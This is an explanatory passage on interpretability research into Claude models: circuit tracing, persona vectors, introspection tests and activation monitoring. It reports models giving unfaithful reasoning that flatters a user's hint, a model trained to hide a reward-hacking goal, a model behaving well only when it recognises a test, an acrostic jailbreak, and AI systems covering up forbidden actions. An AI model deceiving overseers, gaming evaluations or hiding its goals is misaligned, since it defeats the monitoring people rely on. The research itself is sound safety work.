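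Lindsey and his colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. In the others, the cross-layer transcoder may have lacked the right features, or the model may not have planned. In a further test on 25 randomly chosen poems, they injected features for "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After a first line about moonlight, for example, it wrote about a meadow's "verdant green". This shows that a planned word can shape a whole line, though the 70% figure doesn't measure how often the model plans on its own.

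The third case tests whether a model's written reasoning matches its computation. When Haiku worked out $\sqrt{0.64}$, the graph showed that it used the square root of 64, as its written steps implied. When asked for $\cos(23423)$, which it cannot compute directly, it wrote that it had used a calculator. It did not have one, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation, though Lindsey and colleagues noted that the graph could have missed one.

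In another version of the cosine problem, Haiku had to find the cosine and multiply it by 5, and the user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8. According to the graph, it had divided the user's 4 by 5 and presented the result as its own calculation. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or division by 5 moved its response away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's answer, Haiku's written reasoning reliably arrived at the new number, while in the square root problem Haiku kept finding that $\sqrt{64}$ is 8. The examples were somewhat artificial, and the researchers already had a clear guess about what they would find. The graph also couldn't show why Haiku attended to the hint.

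In a multilingual case study, Haiku used largely the same features to compute the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and separate features to track the language of the answer. Languages shared the most features in the middle layers, and shared more in Haiku than in a smaller model, though English remained the default in some ways. Other case studies covered known and unknown answers, the model's explanation of its own addition, refusals and a hidden goal.

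### Where the graphs fall short

These cases are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The case studies show that Haiku can reason in two steps or plan a rhyme, but they give little evidence of how often it does.

One reason for the failures is that the graphs take attention patterns as given. Given a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended, Haiku correctly picks option B, 1945. The graph traces this to a feature that marks tokens following "(B)". It does not show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer, because that information acts by changing which tokens the model attends to. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases in which this made their graphs "essentially useless".

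Tracing also failed on a request with scrambled spelling. Almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't tell where the response came from. Features can also be too narrow. The team wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Researchers can group such features by hand, which helps but adds their own judgment to the result.

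Ameisen and colleagues also measured how well the graphs predict the effects of interventions in general. The influence of one feature on another in the graph correlated at 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. In a broader test, they made the same change to the local replacement model and the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction). The effects diverged more over further layers, especially in size. The graphs are therefore more reliable about which groups of features matter than about exact effects many layers later.

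### The case for exploring without a hypothesis

A simpler way to study the Dallas prompt would be to guess that the model represents Texas and train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect that representation in the activations. Lindsey and colleagues accept that such methods work well once someone has a hypothesis, but argue that finding the right one is often the hardest part and will become harder as models become more capable. Training can produce mechanisms that nobody anticipates, so researchers need a method that requires as few assumptions as possible about what they will find.

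The rhyme case supports this argument, since the researchers began with the wrong hypothesis and corrected it after seeing the graph. The method was also fast. When it worked, a trained researcher could often spot key mechanisms within ten minutes and usually had the overall picture in one or two hours, before follow-up tests. However, the team did not register predictions in advance or run a blinded comparison, and they described as "subjective" their judgment that the graphs had revealed mechanisms they wouldn't have guessed.

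Researchers also have to train a CLT before the method saves them any time. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training one with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, would take over 3,800 hours on an H100 graphics processor. Lindsey and colleagues considered hypothesis-driven methods complementary to circuit tracing, and expected a better method to replace CLTs eventually.

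### Replications and known mechanisms

Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, two participants in Anthropic's fellowship program, developed an open library for circuit tracing. Ameisen and Lindsey mentored them, according to Anthropic's *open source circuit tracing*. Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, lets people generate attribution graphs without running a model themselves. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* lists public CLTs for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B. *CLT-Forge* (2026) describes an open library for training CLTs.

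Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode reviewed the early results in a joint report on Neuronpedia. By then, users had generated over 7,000 graphs on the site. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues reported that the replications reproduced many of the original findings. Gemma 2 2B, a much weaker model than Haiku, also had a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin, alongside a direct shortcut. CLTs generally gave better results than separate transcoders for each layer, even with the same number of parameters, but the difference wasn't dramatic.

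Goodfire, an interpretability company, tried the method on a mechanism that others had already studied in GPT-2, an older language model. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 tends to continue with a number above 11. In *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, the researchers largely followed Anthropic's procedure and found features that made suitable numbers more likely, some only when the first year ended in a number close to 11 and others for any year. Another feature promoted even numbers after odd ones, which seems useless for the task. The method found relevant structure, but the results differed somewhat from the earlier analysis, particularly because many features were so narrow. This may partly reflect how sparse transcoders divide up a computation.

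Addition raises a similar problem. Other researchers have found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using something like trigonometry. Attribution graphs instead show "lookup table" features for particular combinations, such as a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9. The joint report says that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure, because their training rewards preserving information but not its geometry. A graph also describes one calculation at a time, so a general method of adding may be visible only across many prompts.

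### Are CLTs rewarded for skipping steps?

A more basic objection is that a CLT's training can favor an unfaithful circuit, meaning one that gives the right outputs by different steps from the original model's. For example, with $\lambda = c = 1$, a feature that has an activation of 1 and writes a direction of norm 1 at one layer has a penalty of $\tanh(1) \approx 0.76$. If it also writes a direction of norm 1 at a later layer, its joint norm rises to 1.41 and its penalty to about 0.89. This adds only 0.13, while a new feature at the later layer would add 0.76. So if an early feature can predict the result of a later step, the penalty favors leaving that step out.

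Critics demonstrated this with a toy network that checks whether two inputs differ and whether two others differ, then combines the answers in a second layer. A CLT reproduced every output without using any second-layer features. It had learned a lookup table for the 16 possible inputs. Removing the second-layer neuron from the real network stopped it from producing the right answer, so the CLT's circuit had missed a necessary step. Such a table could also fail on inputs outside those 16.

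Ameisen and colleagues had recognized the risk. For a prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark, separate transcoders showed features for the city and the country reinforcing each other over several layers, while the CLT reduced this to a much shorter path. They valued shorter paths because they make graphs easier to read and leave fewer places where a missing feature can break the chain. But if the original model uses those repeated interactions, the CLT's graph misrepresents how it works. The bias toward skipping steps gives more reason to doubt direct paths than the "Texas" step, which appeared despite the bias and passed the swap test.

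Later work on images also gives mixed evidence. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that an image classifier performed almost as well when transcoders replaced only its late layers, but worse when they replaced all layers at all positions. CLTs and separate transcoders behaved very similarly. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adapted attribution graphs to a model that handles images and text, but still relied on human experts to derive the final circuit.

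*DifFRACT* (2026) tested graphs of image generators by trying to correct an object's default color. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, intervening on features chosen from the graph corrected the color more often and destroyed the object less often than intervening on features that were merely active together. The graph therefore contained useful causal information, though intervening on the features chosen from it destroyed a third of the objects.

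Attention needs a different kind of attribution. The score that determines how much one position attends to another depends on both positions' residual streams, $x_q$ and $x_k$. If each is a sum of features with activations $f$ and directions $d$, the score splits into contributions from pairs of features:

$$x_q^\top M x_k = \sum_{i,j} f_i(x_q)\, f_j(x_k)\; d_i^\top M d_j$$

Each layer has several attention heads that move information in different ways, and the matrix $M$ belongs to one of them. In the multiple-choice example, examining pairs of features could show why the model attends to the correct option. But with 200 active features at each position, there are 40,000 pairs for one head and one pair of positions. The joint report by Lindsey and colleagues mentions an extension of attribution graphs that accounts for attention, which no one had yet reproduced on open models.

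## From circuits to personas and introspection, 2025–2026

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" also contained case studies on how accurately a model can describe itself and on what finetuning builds into the Assistant. Lindsey's model psychiatry team later took up both subjects.

### Known answers and invented explanations

Without the dialogue format, Claude 3.5 Haiku continues "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". The model doesn't recognize the name, so it guesses, as pretraining rewards it for doing. When a user asks the Assistant the same thing, Haiku apologizes and says it can't find a record of such a sports figure. Lindsey and colleagues traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" features. Features that respond to any conversation between a human and an assistant directly activate this group, so the Assistant declines by default. Features for unfamiliar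 names also make it more likely to decline.

Haiku does answer "Basketball" for Michael Jordan, because features for familiar people and known answers suppress the default. When the researchers turned these features up in the Batkin prompt, Haiku named a seemingly random sport (chess, in one case). Turning them down in the Jordan prompt sometimes produced words that suggested uncertainty. But activating the "unknown name" features did not make Haiku decline to answer about Jordan, and the interventions that worked had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

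The same features help explain a false citation. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher, Haiku named a famous paper that he did not write. Some "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the name was familiar, and when the researchers turned them down far enough, Haiku declined to answer. When asked about Josh Batson, who co-wrote the Biology paper, Haiku said it could not name a paper. The mechanism may track little more than whether a name is familiar, which is only a rough guide to whether the model can answer. Lindsey and colleagues left open whether it reflects any deeper awareness, and conjectured that more advanced models might show more sophisticated forms.

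Haiku's account of its own arithmetic was wrong. To add 36 and 59, it uses two paths in parallel. One estimates that the sum is near 92, and the other works out that the last digit is 5 because the numbers end in 6 and 9. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Haiku wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, but the graph for this longer conversation showed the same two paths. The model probably learned to explain addition from explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process.

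Although Haiku can misdescribe this calculation, it can also apply it in contexts that never mention addition. The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" is also active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where it helps predict the year 1995 from the volume number and the journal's approximate founding year. Replacing it with the feature for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9" changed the prediction to 1998.

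### What finetuning attached to the Assistant

Haiku refuses to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which produce a toxic gas when mixed, but will write one for either alone. Across many prompts, Lindsey and colleagues found features for specific harms, which are mostly active in the kind of text used for pretraining. These feed into general "harmful request" features, which are mostly active in conversations with the Assistant. CLTs trained only on pretraining text had very few refusal features.

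This suggests that the model learns about many separate kinds of harm in pretraining, and that finetuning then joins them into a general concept that triggers refusals. Lippl and Lindsey's theory of finetuning allows for this kind of reuse. However, the team inferred this sequence from a finished model and did not observe the connections forming.

The process could fail, as it did on a trick prompt that hid the word "bomb" in the first letters of a phrase and asked how to make one. Haiku spelled out the word, began to comply, and then refused at the start of the next sentence. According to the graph, separate paths had produced the letters, and the model had not represented the whole word before writing it. Even afterwards, it apparently failed to connect the word with the request for instructions. Haiku could refuse immediately when the researchers activated a "make a bomb" feature on that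 word at ten times the strength it later reached. The graph did not show why Haiku had not refused earlier, and part of the mechanism ran through attention, which the method takes as given.

The most direct precedent for the work on personas is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025). The study trained a language model to exploit the biases of reward models, separate networks that score a model's responses and are often used in training. Its training data included fictional documents that described these biases, and finetuning then taught it to act on some of them. It began to act on the others too, which suggests that it had learned a general strategy of seeking high scores from reward models. Finetuning also penalized it for mentioning the biases, so it did not reveal its goal when asked.

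Lindsey and colleagues trained a CLT with 10 million features on this model, using the pretraining data and the fictional documents but no finetuning dialogues. In ordinary text, one feature responded almost only to descriptions of the biases. It was also active in all of 100 short messages formatted as dialogues. Without the dialogue format, it was active in only one, a request for a poem, and one of the biases was about poems.

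They then suppressed this and related features in three situations:

| Biased behavior | Did finetuning train it directly? | Effect of suppressing the bias features |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a rhyme about the poem after a poem | No | Probability fell from about 48% to 12% |
| Adding advice to call 911 after a list of law schools | No | Frequency fell from 42% to 6% |
| Recommending chocolate as a soup ingredient | Yes | Answer changed to "vegetables" |

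For the soup, the graph showed stronger paths to "chocolate" that bypassed the bias features. Direct training had apparently created a habit alongside the general goal.

The bias features were active in every conversation, which the team had not expected. Finetuning had probably tied the concept to the Assistant, since this was the simplest way to make the model pursue the goal everywhere. Lindsey and colleagues suggested auditing models by looking for features bound to the dialogue format. But this was an easy case, because documents in the training data spelled out the goal and the researchers knew it in advance.

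### A team for model psychology

Anthropic had begun setting up the model psychiatry team by the summer of 2025. Hayden Field's article for the Verge, *Anthropic studied what gives an AI system its 'personality'*, described a new "AI psychiatry" team that was hiring and that Lindsey had been chosen to lead. The article covered the persona vectors research, which came out at the same time.

In a mentor profile for the research training program MATS, Lindsey lists the team's subjects as introspection, situational awareness, personas and representations of emotion. The team also audits Anthropic's production models, for example by monitoring their activations for signs of deception, manipulation or awareness of being tested. In the April 2026 interview, Lindsey compared interpretability as a whole to neuroscience, and the team's work to the border between cognitive neuroscience and psychology.

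In an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Lindsey's team found internal activity that represented a scenario as fake or as a test. When the researchers suppressed this activity, the model behaved badly more often. Some of its good behavior in tests therefore depended on recognizing them, so ordinary test scores would overstate how well it behaves elsewhere.

### Persona vectors

Chen and colleagues (2025), a group that included Lindsey, looked for directions that correspond to character traits in *Persona Vectors*. They studied evil, sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user too readily) and hallucination. As *Where is the Mind?* (2026) explains, they prompted a model to show a trait and to suppress it, and compared the activations:

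$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{suppressed}}$$

The bars mark averages over responses, and $v$ is the persona vector. The method yields one candidate vector per layer, and the researchers kept the one with the strongest steering effect. Adding $v$ to the residual stream strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait.

Training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. Persona vectors could also predict and control these effects of finetuning. *Where is the Mind?* suggests that they occur because shifting the model along the "evil" direction fits the data more efficiently than learning the narrow behavior by itself.

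The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes two further uses of persona vectors. Developers can measure how far a training example would move the model along a vector, and flag examples that ordinary content filters miss. They can also add the vector for an unwanted trait during finetuning to keep the model from acquiring that trait. If the data would push the model 3 units toward sycophancy and developers add those 3 units themselves, the weights don't need to change in that direction. When developers remove the vector after finetuning, the model is about as sycophantic as it was before.

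Later work from Anthropic extended the approach to other parts of the Assistant's character. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) compared the default Assistant with other roles a model can play, and *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* examined what underlies apparently emotional behavior.

### Can a model detect a change in its own activations?

A model's statements about itself are poor evidence of introspection because it could have learned them from text, as with the claim that it carried the 1 when adding. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), first released in 2025, Lindsey addressed this problem by changing a model's internal state and then asking the model about it. Lindsey added a steering vector for a concept such as "bread" to the residual stream, told the model that a thought might be injected, and asked whether it detected one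 and what it was about. Claude models, especially Opus 4 and 4.1, sometimes noticed the injection and named the concept.

Lindsey set four criteria for counting a model's report about its internal state as introspection. The report must be accurate, and it must be grounded, so that a different internal state would have led to a different report. The information must reach the report internally, not through text the model has already written. The model must also represent the fact that it is in that state, which excludes cases where steering merely makes a model talk about bread.

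For this reason, noticing the injection is more interesting than naming it. Lindsey pointed out that models had never undergone concept injection in training, so whatever mechanism detects it must have developed for some other purpose. The experiments gave no evidence of a general ability to introspect. The simplest explanation was that several narrow circuits produced the results, and some of them might not be introspective.

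In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), researchers from Anthropic, its fellows program, MIT and Constellation looked for these circuits in open models. They injected 500 concepts into Google's Gemma3-27B. The model detected 242 of them at least 32% of the time and never reported a concept when none had been injected.

The ability to detect injections came from finetuning. The base version of Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. The researchers also tested OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model with public checkpoints from several training stages. After training on example responses, its detection rate was 11.5 percentage points below its false positive rate. After the next stage, which used pairs of preferred and rejected responses, it was 9.8 points above. Gemma detected injections most reliably when it answered as the Assistant. When the researchers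 recast the question as a story or as a conversation between named characters, it claimed injections that had not happened.

Whether the model detects a concept vector depends on more than whether the vector happens to push it toward answering "yes". The researchers found the single direction that best separated detected from undetected concepts, and swapped only that component between the two groups. Detection of the first group fell from 66.1% to 39.0%, but swapping everything except that component reduced it nearly as much, to 44.4%. For 23% of the pairs of detected concepts that they tried, the model also detected both the difference between the two vectors and its exact opposite, which a single "yes" direction can't explain.

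They traced detection to two groups of features. "Gate" features promote the answer "No" by default. "Evidence carrier" features in earlier layers respond to many kinds of injected vector and suppress the gates. Naming the concept depends on largely different mechanisms in later layers. The default "No" seems to hide some of the model's ability to detect injections. At a lower injection strength, removing the directions involved in refusals raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%.

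Singh and colleagues (2026) objected that such results are consistent with generic anomaly detection, in which a model might register that something is unusual without any separate process that represents its own states. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) replies that anomaly detection and introspection are compatible. Under Lindsey's criteria, detecting an internal change is introspective if the report is grounded and internal and doesn't just translate the change directly into an answer.

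The reply works if introspection means only this, but it partly settles the question by definition. The separation between detecting and naming fits the objection fairly well, because a model can apparently detect a disturbance through one mechanism and identify it through another. The evidence supports the claim that models have limited access to some of their internal changes, which is far less than people usually mean by introspection.

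### How much came from circuit tracing?

This research has the same leader as the Biology paper and covers many of the same subjects, but its methods come from more varied sources.

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) traces persona vectors to contrastive activation addition, a steering method that other researchers formalized in 2024. The method subtracts one set of activations from another and needs no sparse dictionary. Lindsey's earlier attempts at subtraction, for *Scaling Monosemanticity*, had mostly failed, but they used only one or two examples of each concept. The success of persona vectors shows how much this simple method can do with more examples. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) describes similar steering vectors, made by subtracting the default Assistant's activations from those of the model playing a role.

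The evaluation-awareness result also depended less on circuit analysis than one might expect. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind attributed it to a simple difference in activations, which required no reverse engineering of the model.

The clearest reuse is in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, which used transcoder features to find the gates and evidence carriers. Predictions from 4,500 transcoder features accounted for 62% of the variation in how often the model detected different concepts, compared with 44% for predictions from the concept vectors alone. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* takes its four criteria from Lindsey, but its circuit methods come from work on attention heads published between 2021 and 2023, before CLTs existed.

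The findings also resemble each other. In Haiku, "known answer" features suppress a default of declining to answer, and in Gemma, evidence carriers suppress a default of denying an injection. Both defaults are strongest in the Assistant, and both probably come partly from finetuning. But the findings come from different models and tasks, and similar wiring isn't evidence of a shared mechanism. The Biology paper may have made such a pattern easier to recognize, which is a weaker influence than supplying the method.

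Researchers also begin the newer experiments by choosing a target, either a trait for a persona vector or a concept to inject in an introspection test. This departs from the open-ended exploration that the Biology paper had argued for. A persona vector for sycophancy can't reveal a trait that nobody thought to look for. Still, testing whether a model can notice a change requires someone to make a known change.

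A later method again let researchers explore activations without choosing a concept first. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, including Lindsey, trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description. As with an SAE, training rewards accurate reconstruction, but the middle step is text instead of a list of features. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites the fact that SAEs and attribution graphs "don't speak for themselves" as a reason for the method's appeal.

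During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model represented a situation as a test without writing this in its output. Training doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, so a readable description could be wrong, and the researchers checked their findings with independent methods.

### The priorities of December 2026

By then, other groups had also moved away from complete explanations. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to problems where progress could be measured. They used the evaluation-awareness work by Lindsey's team as their motivating example.

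On 3 December 2026, Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic, where the interpretability team had shifted much of its effort over the previous year toward research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating activations into text was proving tractable.

Lindsey also gave reasons about the models themselves. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so developers who read only the written reasoning may miss more. Claude and other AI systems had also carried out cyberattacks on real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators of such cases need to know what led the model to act, and its written account may not include that.

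The team now focuses on detecting misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behavior. It also does basic research on how models think and generalize. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that turn activations into text, but the team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.
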